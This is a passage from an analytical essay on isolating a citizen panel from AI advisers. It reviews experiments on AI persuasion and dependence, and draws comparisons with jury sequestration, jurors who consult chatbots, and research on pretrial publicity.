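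Venerina and colleagues call the AI with reasons and the human majority functionally equivalent because the difference between them was not significant. The sample is too small to support that claim. Judging by the standard error, the true difference could be as large as 0.40, which is more than the difference the reasons made.

The groups differed more clearly when participants, after answering aloud, answered again in private on a form. In the group with the human majority, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent for the AI that gave none. People who went along with the human majority often still disagreed with it, while those who went along with the AI's reasons seem to have believed their spoken answers, at least until the end of the session.

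A secret ballot costs almost nothing and can protect panel members from pressure by their neighbours, but it would not help against an argument that a member has already accepted. One participant who heard the AI's reasons admitted in an interview that there had been "something of a hint", though they still felt that the decision was entirely their own.

The "AI" in this experiment was a set of synthetic-voice recordings that a staff member played at the right moments. The result therefore concerns what people do when they believe an AI is advising them. Nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted.

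Reasons don't always matter this much. In one of the three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), good reasons persuaded people no better than no reasons, although absurd reasons may have put them off. In another, people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found AI advice on everyday dilemmas just as persuasive. These results may be compatible with those of the Russian experiment, where the AI gave answers that most people reject and some participants who heard no explanation assumed that it was badly trained. A justification might make a strange answer more persuasive but add little to a sensible one.

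Having already decided a moral question offers limited protection against a chatbot's arguments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan to decide two trolley dilemmas, then showed them arguments from ChatGPT against their decisions. About a third changed sides (32 per cent on whether to pull a switch, 37 per cent on whether to push a man off a bridge). People who had been unsure changed more often, but previous experience with chatbots made no difference, so people who have never used one may be no harder to persuade. The experiment had no comparison group that heard a human's argument or simply thought again, and some people would probably have changed sides anyway.

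### AI against skilled human persuaders

Members of a quarantined panel would still hear from human witnesses and from each other, so it matters whether AI persuades people more effectively than other people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human, and measured each shift in rating against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

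| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited at random | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, and a vote on which issues to use | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
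| AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

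In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gave. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI produced about 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The limits cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and the kinds of persuader that made more claims changed more minds.

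Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

As a milder alternative to a ban, organisers could give members an AI that writes fifty words at a time and makes them wait. On this evidence, it would be about as persuasive as a well-coached debater, who can still move people nearly ten points, and its false claims would still reach members. But a ban on chatbots wouldn't prevent a human witness from bringing pages of AI-written claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying and pasting to stop their human persuaders from doing something similar.

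The experiments concerned policy rather than moral verdicts, and the participants were online volunteers talking to strangers by text. Someone the participants know, such as a sister or a family doctor, might be more persuasive than a debating champion.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied conversations closer to ordinary use, in which chatbots are usually not instructed to change people's minds. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic with the model as a thinking partner, and the others talked about travel. The topics covered 65 proposals, from tax reform to how human-like a chatbot should be.

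The researchers compared the average change of opinion on each proposal with the change in earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens had read balanced material and discussed the same proposals. Support for a proposal tended to shift in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the general political questions and those about AI, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models also changed people's opinions in similar ways.

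The chatbots did not reproduce one benefit of the polls, which had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

The study weakens the simplest case for exclusion, which treats all AI influence as contamination. If an ordinary chatbot tends to push people the way a balanced discussion would, a panel gains less from excluding it, and its members lose a quick source of information. But an association across 65 proposals can easily hold even if chatbots and discussion push people in opposite directions on some of them, and a panel might be judging one of those. More than half of the proposals were about chatbots themselves, and the companies that make chatbots have an interest in the answers. The agreement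 could also come partly from a shared slant, if the experts who prepare briefing material for polls lean the same way as the text that models learn from. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes of opinion may come about in different ways.

The result also describes the models' default behaviour, which a developer can change. The Hong Kong researchers used a page or two of instructions to make an ordinary commercial model argue for leniency or strictness. A panel that relied on *DeliberationBench* for reassurance would need to know that nobody had since given the model such instructions.

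Hewitt and colleagues also needed a record of how people change their minds without a chatbot to make their comparison. Their polls date from 2019 to 2023, and they left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since then. Keeping the benchmark current will require new polls. If the respondents have spent years talking to AI, agreement between them and a chatbot will be less reassuring. So even someone who wants to let AI into most public deliberation has a reason to keep some panels away from it as comparison groups.

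### Judging just after the help stops

Taking AI away could itself make people worse at the task. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had lost it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it, and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent.

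Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the assistant answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, against 89 per cent in the control group.

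The losses were mostly among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. In the second experiment they solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The groups had done about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few instant answers people expect every task to take seconds, so ordinary effort feels too slow.

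It is still unclear whether regular AI users make worse judges just after organisers take their phones away. People in both groups presumably used AI in their daily lives, so the experiments measured the effect of about ten extra minutes of AI use and did not compare users with non-users. Unlike fraction problems, moral questions may not have right answers. Participants could also skip a problem without penalty, whereas a panel member who gives up on a document has to face the other members the next morning. The reading result is the most worrying for a panel, because members have to read a lot of difficult material, and someone who gives up partway may end up relying on whoever finished.

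Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and did not test them again. If the drop is mostly annoyance at losing a tool, it could pass within days. But a month may not be enough to restore people's patience if years of use have weakened it. Organisers could allow for both possibilities by scheduling several days of reading and discussion before any vote, and by giving members a short comprehension test at the beginning and end.

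### How long a washout would have to last

The right length for a washout period depends on how fast an effect fades. If an effect starts at size d and halves every h weeks, its size after t weeks is d × 2^(−t/h). When d is 0.8 and h is 4, the effect is 0.4 after four weeks, 0.2 after eight and 0.1 after twelve. Organisers willing to ignore an effect of 0.1 would then wait twelve weeks. They would wait six weeks if h were 2 and thirty if h were 10.

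The moral-judgement experiment gives no usable value of h. For the arguments in favour of leniency, the reported effect size rose from 0.735 to 1.038 over two weeks, so the formula gives an h of about minus four. At that rate the effect would double every four weeks and exceed 40 standard deviations within six months, which is impossible on a nine-point scale. The change in ratings between the end of the session and the only follow-up was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been growing, steady or shrinking.

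Hackenburg and colleagues have better evidence on whether these effects fade, although it concerns policy. In September 2026 they recontacted their participants, and 2,782 rated their proposals again, half of them at least ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

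If the AI's effect on attitudes shrank by the same proportion each week over ten months, it halved about every 16 weeks. Given the uncertainty in the final measurement, the half-life could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 weeks. With a half-life of 16 weeks, a panel that waited a month would still have about 84 per cent of the original effect, and the effect would take more than a year to fall from 12.9 points to 1.

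Two measurements, however, cannot show that the effect faded at a steady rate. Most of it may have faded in the first two weeks, leaving a small remainder that hardly fades. If so, a short washout would remove nearly as much of the effect as a long one. The figures also come from people who had only one or a few conversations on each issue. Someone who has asked the same adviser about her mother every week for five years may have a much more settled opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

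The participants also lived normally during those ten months. Some probably used AI again, which could have sustained the effect. Many probably read the news and argued with friends, and hearing the other side may have weakened it. People in isolation would hear less of the other side unless the organisers supplied it, so the effect could fade more slowly for them. Researchers could test this by giving several hundred people the same conversations about moral questions, keeping half of them off AI afterwards, and asking for their judgements again after one, four, twelve and twenty-six weeks.

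## The sequestered jury

Courts have long experience of keeping new influences away from jurors, though they can't undo the ones jurors bring with them. Judges sequester a jury so that its members decide only on what they heard in court. Few other institutions isolate ordinary people so strictly in order to get a judgement from them.

### Life in the hotel

Court officers, called bailiffs or marshals in some places, escort the jurors between the hotel and the courthouse. They monitor telephone calls and family visits and censor newspapers and television, as the Los Angeles Times described after the O.J. Simpson trial of 1995. In dangerous cases, according to Consumer Legal Services' *How Courts Care for Jurors in High Profile Cases*, marshals may also keep the hotel secret and vary where they pick up jurors.

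Sequestering a jury requires many small decisions. Jeff Welty's *Jury Sequestration* relays a list of them from a handbook for judges, including whether a juror may jog without an escort, who pays for snacks, how to handle an emergency at home, and whether partners may stay overnight. Jurors raised that last question in 1992 at the trial of the New York crime boss John Gotti, after weeks away from home. The judge didn't know how to answer, and neither did the colleagues he consulted.

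Jurors are tempted to evade rules this strict. In one trial, sequestered jurors made a television aerial from a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes, Tom Munsterman told the Los Angeles Times. He directed the Center for Jury Studies at the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises American courts.

A court that sequesters a jury tries to keep out news and opinion about one case, which an officer can recognise and cut out of the jurors' newspapers. The organisers of a quarantined panel would have a harder job, because they can't tell by looking which newspaper columns an AI helped to write.

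Sequestered jurors spend all day together but may not discuss the trial until the judge sends them to deliberate. Judges in California have had to warn jurors about this rule since 1872. Defence lawyers value the rule because the prosecution presents its case first, and jurors who talk early may make up their minds before hearing the defence. Reformers argue that nobody obeys it completely, and that talking helps jurors remember evidence and relieves stress. A judge in Tucson let jurors in two murder trials discuss the evidence during the trial, provided that all of them were present and none settled on a final opinion. He thought it worked well, though he had no comparison group.

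Members of a moral panel need to talk from the start, so the panel would have no rule against early discussion, but the order of the witnesses could still affect the result. If defenders of the family adviser speak on the first weekend and its critics on the last, members may have made up their minds before hearing the critics. Organisers with several panels could reverse the order for half of them and see whether the verdicts differ.

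### The whole trial or only the deliberations

Full sequestration runs from the start of the trial to the verdict and can last for months. In the milder form, which covers only the deliberations, jurors go home every evening while they are hearing evidence. Once they are deliberating, they stay in a hotel if they haven't agreed by nightfall.

California law left the choice to the judge. *Judges Aren't Sequestered; Why Juries?* (1994), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece from before the Simpson trial, argued for limited sequestration, conceding that it carries some risk but calling it fairer to the jurors and to both sides. Some judges don't sequester the jury at all. According to the ABA Journal's *US judge says he can't afford to sequester jurors in gang case*, a federal judge in a New York gang trial accepted that the jury needed protection but refused to pay for a hotel during budget cuts.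 He kept the jurors' names secret instead.

The two forms are easy to confuse in the statistics. Munsterman said in 1995 that he would be surprised if American courts sequestered 100 juries a year, out of about 150,000 jury trials. Yet *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), a report by that state's court system, counts more than 14,000 people who avoided a hotel stay in about four years after the state relaxed its sequestration rules. At twelve to a jury, that is roughly 300 juries a year in one state, and New York was still sequestering others. Munsterman's estimate makes sense only if he meant full sequestration.

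A quarantined panel could also use the milder form, with members living at home during the briefing and moving to a hotel for the last few days. This would be cheaper and kinder, and more people could take part. But a panel member with an AI adviser at home will probably hear from it that evening, whereas a juror's family may never mention the trial.

### The Simpson jury

O.J. Simpson, a retired American football star, stood trial in Los Angeles for the murders of his former wife and her friend. Judge Lance Ito kept the jury sequestered throughout. Accounts of the trial usually report 265 days of isolation and ten dismissed jurors.

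The Los Angeles Times' *Under Pressure, Isolation*, published shortly before the verdict, describes Tracy Hampton, a 25-year-old flight attendant who asked to leave the jury because of stress and depression. She was in hospital two days after Ito released her in May. Another dismissed juror, Tracy Kennedy, attempted suicide later that month and blamed his depression on the strain of sequestration. Dismissed jurors also complained of racial tension, personality clashes and gruesome evidence, so isolation was only one possible cause of harm.

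Lionel Cryer stayed to the end. He told the Los Angeles Times that sequestration had made him "stir-crazy", and he needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure during the trial. The jurors deliberated for about four hours before finding Simpson not guilty. Ito delayed the reading of the verdict until the next day, and Cryer said the jurors were crushed to learn they had to spend one more night in the hotel.

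Neil Vidmar, who studied juries at Duke University, didn't see how the jurors could have weighed both sides properly in four hours, and he blamed the length of their isolation. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that all twelve had the same doubt after listening to the same evidence for months. Other experts conceded that a longer discussion might not have changed the verdict. The short deliberation certainly damaged confidence in the result, since, as the law professor Myrna Raeder pointed out, many people would assume that the jurors just wanted to get out. A panel that rejected the view of 68 per cent of the country would be very vulnerable to that suspicion, whether or not it was true.

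Munsterman had another explanation for the speed. The jurors said they hadn't discussed the case beforehand, but he believed that people living so closely together had shown each other what they thought without breaking the rule against discussing it. If one juror comes back from a day of the coroner's testimony, rolls his eyes and asks how many more days of this there will be, the others learn something about his view of the evidence. Jurors who go home at night have fewer chances to do this.

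Munsterman knew a great deal about juries, but he was inferring what had happened, and nobody had recorded the jurors' opinions during the trial. If he was right, the jury lost some of the benefit of having twelve members. Twelve people who err independently provide a good check on one another. If their errors are correlated at 0.2, their average is only about as reliable as that of four independent people (12 divided by 1 + 11 × 0.2). Deliberation also makes people's errors more alike, but it at least involves giving each other their reasons.

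Panel organisers could find out when opinions converge by asking each member to write down a provisional view every evening and seal it. But writing down a view might make people reluctant to change it, so organisers would be wise to do this with only some panels.

### New York stops requiring it

Until 1995, New York was the only state that made judges sequester deliberating juries in every criminal case. Jurors went to a hotel even if no newspaper had mentioned the crime. The policy cost about $4 million a year.

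In July 1995, the state began letting judges send deliberating jurors home in all but the most serious cases. According to *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State*, this had saved nearly $3.5 million by April 1999. That is less than $1 million a year, so most of the $4 million presumably went on the serious felonies that the change did not cover. The savings came to about $250 for each juror sent home, which suggests that a typical stay was short. In the first two years, about three quarters of the savings came from overtime for the jurors' guards, and only about 2 per cent from meals. The state abolished the rest of the requirement in 2001.

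The reform was meant to save money, disrupt jurors' lives less, and let people serve who couldn't spend the night away for family or religious reasons. Including them made juries more like the population. Isolation would also make a panel on what grown children owe their parents less representative, because a month in a hotel would exclude most people who are looking after an elderly mother.

Opponents had predicted more mistrials, but the courts reported no increase. Nobody appears to have compared the verdicts, although New York had enough cases for a comparison. The 14,000 jurors correspond to nearly 1,200 juries. If about 70 per cent of such juries convict, comparing them with the same number from before the change would have given a margin of error of about four percentage points. Serious felony trials, which remained under the old rule, could have served as a control for other changes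 in crime and policing. Even a clear result would have applied mainly to jurors kept in a hotel for a night or two, not for a month.

A Bronx robbery trial, *People v. Pena* (2000), shows why some judges disliked the rule that remained. The jury began deliberating on a Wednesday afternoon and spent that night and the next in a hotel. Jurors complained in notes to the judge that at least one of them was refusing to deliberate, and on Friday the jury declared itself "hopelessly deadlocked". A defence lawyer was unavailable until Sunday evening because of a Jewish holiday, so the jurors could do nothing over the weekend. The baseball World Series between two New York teams had also filled the usual hotels. Judge Troy Webber could declare a mistrial, send the jurors to a distant hotel for three nights, or let them go home.

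The charges were serious enough that sequestration was compulsory. A defendant could waive it, as one had in *People v. Marte-Nuesi*, but both men in this case refused. Webber sent the jurors home anyway. She made each of them promise in open court not to discuss the case or follow any news about it, and questioned them individually on Monday. All said they had kept their promise, and within days they reached a unanimous verdict.

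Webber argued that three idle nights in a hotel threatened the verdict more than a weekend at home would, because jurors might agree on anything to avoid the stay. She also saw no reason to trust jurors' promises less at home than in a hotel. Her reasoning depended on the fact that the press had not covered the case and nobody had tried to contact the jurors. Panel members sent home would not be as free of outside influence where most of the country uses an AI adviser, and one might consult it out of habit without feeling that she had broken a promise.

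### How confinement could change a verdict

There is reasonable evidence that jury service can be stressful, but much less evidence about how that stress affects verdicts. The National Center for State Courts' *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998) draws on information from more than 1,300 judges, jurors and people who reported for duty but never sat on a jury. About a third of those who reported for duty felt some stress, though few had clinical levels of symptoms. Among 37 jurors in death penalty cases, 86 per cent felt some stress, compared with 25 per cent of 432 people who were never assigned to a trial. *A Disturbing Verdict* (Claunch, 2023) cites another study in which 36 per cent of 1,198 jurors from capital cases reported insomnia and loss of appetite.

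These figures don't isolate the effect of sequestration. Judges tend to use it in long, famous and violent trials, which would distress jurors even if they went home each night. A panel discussing family duty would see no photographs of murder victims, so it should avoid the worst of this distress. Its members would still be unable to predict or control what happened to them, which was a common cause of stress in the National Center for State Courts study. After the Simpson trial, Munsterman planned to advise judges to let jurors help write the rules of their own sequestration. Panel organisers could easily let their members do the same.

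Confinement may lead jurors to form cliques with people like themselves and carry those cliques into deliberations. This is mostly conjecture, supported by a few interviews, though dismissed Simpson jurors did complain of racial tension. But a jury can also split without being sequestered. Hazel Thornton, a juror in the murder trial of Erik Menendez, told the Los Angeles Times that an early vote had divided her jury exactly by sex, with six men for first-degree murder and six women for manslaughter. They argued for almost a month, and the phrases "you men" and "you women" kept coming up. Mary Bradford, a retired schoolteacher who led a different jury, avoided an early vote. She began each day by asking people how they had slept and what was bothering them. Her jury deliberated for eight days, voted once and was unanimous.

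Living together might also help by making the panel more cohesive. James Levine, a criminal justice researcher at John Jay College, said there was "a tiny bit of evidence" that sequestration has this effect on juries. Cohesion would make serving on a panel more pleasant, but members who have become friends may find it harder to disagree.

Jurors who resent their confinement may also hold it against one side. Levine raised the possibility that they do this without realising it, but he had only suggestive evidence. It isn't clear which side would suffer, because jurors could blame the prosecutor for bringing the case or the defendant for making it necessary. On a moral panel, members who miss their AI adviser might defend its views out of annoyance with the organisers, while others might blame AI for their isolation and vote against it.

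The effect of confinement matters particularly if the sequestered panel serves as a comparison group. Suppose 68 per cent of people living at home with the AI adviser approve of the new attitude to parents, but only 45 per cent of people staying in a hotel without it do. The 23-point difference combines the effect of losing the adviser with the effect of being confined to a hotel. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group that stays in the same hotel but keeps the adviser. If 60 per cent of that group approved, confinement would account for about 8 of the 23 points and the loss of the adviser for about 15.

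Jurors might also give in to the majority in order to get home. The evidence for this is interviews and the expectations of people who know courts well. Levine raised the possibility, Webber acted on it, and Cryer wondered whether the Simpson jury finished quickly because of its ordeal. In the trial of four men accused of beating a truck driver during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, a sequestered juror reportedly ran down the hotel corridor wailing that she couldn't take it any more. None of this measures how often jurors change their votes. New York's records might have done so, because hurried juries should have reached more of their verdicts just before the hour when officers would have taken them to the hotel.

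A panel can avoid much of this problem because its organisers set the timetable. Jurors go home as soon as they agree, so holdouts keep everyone else in the hotel. If a panel finishes on a fixed date and can report a divided vote, nobody gets home sooner by giving in.

### The people who guard the jury

Whoever enforces the isolation has more contact with the jurors than anyone else from outside. Critics suspect that sequestration favours the prosecution, because jurors spend weeks with court officers, whom they may associate with the police. No study appears to have tested this by comparing verdicts.

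The law takes the risk seriously. The New York statute that Webber applied barred officers from talking to deliberating jurors except on practical matters or with the court's permission. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) describes a case in which a court stenographer went into the jury room to read the judge's instructions aloud. The court held that this was risky because she might misread a passage or emphasize the wrong words. In a later case, a federal appeals court was less troubled by a technician who helped a jury with a video. He knew nothing about the trial, and the recording didn't depend on his voice or interpretation.

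It is harder to stop jurors from becoming attached to the people who look after them. In April 1995, the Simpson jurors protested when the court removed some of their bailiffs, in what newspapers called a jury revolt. Welty attributes the revolt to the restrictions of sequestration, and the Los Angeles Times to the loss of the bailiffs. Both may be right, since friendly guards would matter more to people who had few visitors. The protest suggests that jurors cared about their guards, but we can't tell from it whether the guards affected what they thought of the evidence.

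A quarantined panel would need drivers, cooks, facilitators and people to check the post. Unless these staff are isolated too, they will use the same AI adviser as everyone else when they go home each evening and come back the next morning with its phrases. They could then influence the panel without meaning to. For example, a facilitator who has absorbed the adviser's view of family duty may look more interested when a member expresses it.

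Organisers could require staff to stay off AI for the duration, or recruit people who already avoid it. They could also rotate staff to limit any one person's influence, but the rotation would have to start on the first day, because the Simpson jurors reacted badly to losing staff they had come to know. Unlike the organisers of a trial, they can record conversations between staff and members and let critics examine them afterwards. But members might resent being recorded, and organisers are trying to avoid resentment as well as staff influence.

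### Jurors who ask a chatbot

Courts have begun to deal with AI as an outside influence on juries. On 16 June 2026, a judge in Georgia was choosing a jury for the trial of Lacy Boles, whom prosecutors accused of murdering her husband. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and told others in the pool about its answer. The court clerk informed the judge, who held the prospective juror in contempt, released the whole pool and postponed the trial until November.

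On the same day, a judge in Los Angeles declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown. Camila Curcio (2026), in *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*, reports that a juror had researched the case online and shared the results with other jurors. She does not mention a chatbot, but the juror's search did much the same damage.

In both cases, the person had talked about it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question alone and tells no one leaves no witness. If one in five jurors who consulted a chatbot told another juror, and half of those conversations got back to the judge, nine in ten cases would stay hidden. The few public examples are therefore little evidence of how often it happens. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), a commentary written for defence lawyers, found no report of a civil verdict overturned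 because a juror used AI, and suggests that such misconduct has probably gone undetected.

The commentary also explains why a chatbot may be worse than a search engine. A juror who looks up negligence on Wikipedia probably knows that the article is informal. A chatbot gives her a confident answer that sounds like law, perhaps with invented citations, and the answer may not reflect the relevant state's rules. If the court finds out, it has to establish which chatbot she used, what she asked, what answers she got, and whether any of this affected the verdict.

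The National Law Review advises lawyers to ask about AI use during voir dire, the questioning of possible jurors before a trial, and to request instructions that forbid generative AI by name. Older warnings, such as those Webber gave in 2000 about newspapers, radio and television, could easily miss AI use. A juror today might understand that she mustn't research the case and still ask her phone what "reasonable doubt" means, because that feels to her like using a dictionary. A panel's rules would need examples like this, and should probably also cover translation, spelling and summaries.

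Taking away phones would prevent most secret use once the panel had started. It would not have helped in Georgia, where the prospective juror consulted ChatGPT before the jury was formed. It also can't remove attitudes that people have already formed by using AI. In June 2026, a Los Angeles jury split ten to two in favour of the defence and failed to reach a verdict on whether Jonathan Rinderknecht had started the Pacific Palisades fire. The prosecution had used his ChatGPT logs as evidence. TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him to the Pacific Palisades fire* (2026) reports that a juror who talks to ChatGPT all the time was angry afterwards that prosecutors had treated Rinderknecht's use of it as a character flaw. The juror's own habit predated the trial, though the remark doesn't prove that it decided a vote.

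## Pretrial publicity: jurors exposed before isolation begins

A juror may have spent months reading news coverage of a case before the court isolates her. Lawyers call this coverage pretrial publicity. Psychologists have run many experiments on it, and it is the best-studied example of an outside influence that reaches people before they have to judge something.

### Irvin v. Dowd

In April 1955, police in Indiana arrested Leslie Irvin after six murders around the city of Evansville. Soon afterwards, the prosecutor and the police announced that he had confessed to all six. Irvin's lawyer asked to move the trial, but the court sent it only to the next county, a rural area of about 30,000 people. Newspapers carrying the story reached about 95 per cent of homes there. A reporter asked people in the street what punishment Irvin deserved, and local stations broadcast the answers. The court refused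 to move the trial again, apparently because state law allowed only one move.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961) describes how hard it was to find a jury for Irvin's murder trial. The voir dire lasted about four weeks and drew on a panel of 430 people. The judge excused 268 of them because they had fixed opinions about Irvin's guilt. Of the roughly 420 people who answered a question about his guilt, 370 had some opinion, ranging from suspicion to certainty. Eight of the twelve jurors chosen thought he was guilty, but each said they could still be impartial. The jury convicted Irvin, and he was sentenced to death.

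The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, leaving Indiana free to try him again. It held that jurors could know about an important local case, and even have an opinion on it, as long as they could lay that opinion aside and decide on the evidence. But the Court gave little weight to these jurors' assurances that they could do so. One had told the trial court, "You can't forget what you hear and see." The Court accepted that the jurors were sincere, but thought that people often say they will be fair because they have to answer in front of others. It also thought that an opinion, once formed, keeps affecting a person's reasoning without her noticing.

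Members of a quarantined panel would feel the same pressure if an organiser asked them, in front of the others, whether the family adviser had influenced them. When asked a more revealing question, some of the prospective jurors in Indiana admitted that if they were in Irvin's place, they would not want a juror with their own opinions. Organisers could ask a regular user of the adviser something similar, such as whether a person who distrusted it would be right to accept her as a judge. She could answer that honestly without calling herself biased.

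### Skilling and the large city

Later courts treated Irvin's trial as an extreme case. In *Murphy v. Florida* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court listed it among a few trials whose atmosphere the press had "utterly corrupted". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court refused to presume that publicity had made a trial unfair in Houston, a much larger place. Jeffrey Skilling had been chief executive of Enron, a Houston energy company. Many local people lost their jobs or savings when it collapsed in 2001, more than four years before his trial.

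The majority reasoned that a city with about 4.5 million eligible jurors must contain twelve impartial ones. It added that the press had reported no confession by Skilling, and that the jury had acquitted him on nine counts, which a jury determined to convict seemed unlikely to do. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed because she thought the trial judge's questioning of jurors, which took about five hours, was inadequate given the depth of local anger.

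A large city is likely to have residents unaffected by the coverage, but its size doesn't help a judge recognise them. If only 1 per cent of Houston's eligible jurors were unaffected, that would still be 45,000 people, far more than any court needs. But a judge who couldn't identify them and picked twelve jurors at random would have only about an 11 per cent chance of getting even one.

### How a mock-jury experiment works

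Researchers can rarely watch real juries at work. After a group from the University of Chicago taped several federal juries in 1955, public protest led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Most researchers therefore use mock juries, whose members know that their verdict will not send anyone to prison.

Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough (2011) used a common design in which some participants read news articles that made a defendant look bad, some read articles that made him look good, and others read unrelated articles. A week later they all watched the same videotaped murder trial and judged whether he was guilty. Because everyone saw the same trial, researchers can attribute differences between the groups' verdicts to the articles if the groups were alike to begin with. Both kinds of publicity changed the verdicts and how credible the defendant seemed.

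Real trials differ from mock-jury experiments in several ways. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated, 136 of which used mock juries. Many of the participants were students, and a typical mock jury had 30 minutes to reach a verdict. Participants in publicity experiments also tend to read a few articles in one sitting, while the people of Gibson County, where Irvin stood trial, were exposed to the story for months.

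Jon Bruschke, a critic of this research, thinks its flaws exaggerate the effect. According to Cal State Fullerton's *Pretrial Publicity Effect Is Limited*, he points out that laboratory studies leave at most a few weeks between the publicity and the verdict, while real delays run from six months to two years. But laboratory studies could also understate the effect, because their publicity is so mild. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm*, published in 2014, compared exposure in the laboratory with exposure in ordinary life. Its mock jurors judged a real trial, and 115 of them had come across the coverage on their own, while others read it for the experiment. The effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. A sample this size could easily miss a moderate difference, but the result makes it less likely that the laboratory creates the whole effect.

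### How large the effect is

In 1999, Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 44 tests, with a total of 5,755 participants, in a meta-analysis. People who had seen negative publicity were more likely to judge the defendant guilty, with an average correlation of 0.16. If half of all participants convict, this correlation means that about 58 per cent of the exposed group convict, compared with about 42 per cent of the others.

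The effect was larger when the publicity was real, when it contained several damaging points, and when the participants came from the pool of potential jurors instead of a university. It was also larger in cases of murder, sexual abuse or drugs, and when more time had passed between the publicity and the judgement.

*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, covers 98 effects. It found that hostile publicity raises people's belief in a defendant's guilt and favourable publicity lowers it. The size of the effect varied with factors including the medium, the delay, the type of crime and whether the study had been published, so no single average will fit a particular case well.

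*The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects* (Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues, 2016) reports that roughly equal numbers of studies have found an effect, no effect and mixed results. A real but modest effect would produce about this pattern. The tests in the 1999 meta-analysis averaged about 130 participants, and a test of that size would detect a correlation of 0.16 less than half the time.

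### Screening people by asking them

Voir dire can remove biased jurors only if somebody can identify them. Kerr, Kramer and colleagues (1991), in *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases*, asked experienced judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers which mock jurors they would remove from a case with heavy publicity. Jurors who admitted they might find it hard to disregard the publicity were no more likely to convict than jurors who did not. The jurors the professionals would have removed were no more biased than the ones they would have kept. After all the removals, the remaining jurors still reached different verdicts from people who had never seen the publicity.

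*Pretrial Publicity, Voir Dire, and Challenges for Cause* (The Jury Expert, 2013) reports that Robertson and colleagues found the same problem in civil cases, where jurors could neither accurately diagnose their own bias nor set it aside.

When most people have been influenced, even a fairly good screening question would only slightly reduce their share of the candidates. Suppose that 80 out of 100 candidates have absorbed the adviser's view of family duty without thinking it through. A question removes 60 per cent of them, but also wrongly removes 40 per cent of the other 20. That leaves 32 influenced candidates and 12 others, so the influenced share falls only from 80 to 73 per cent.

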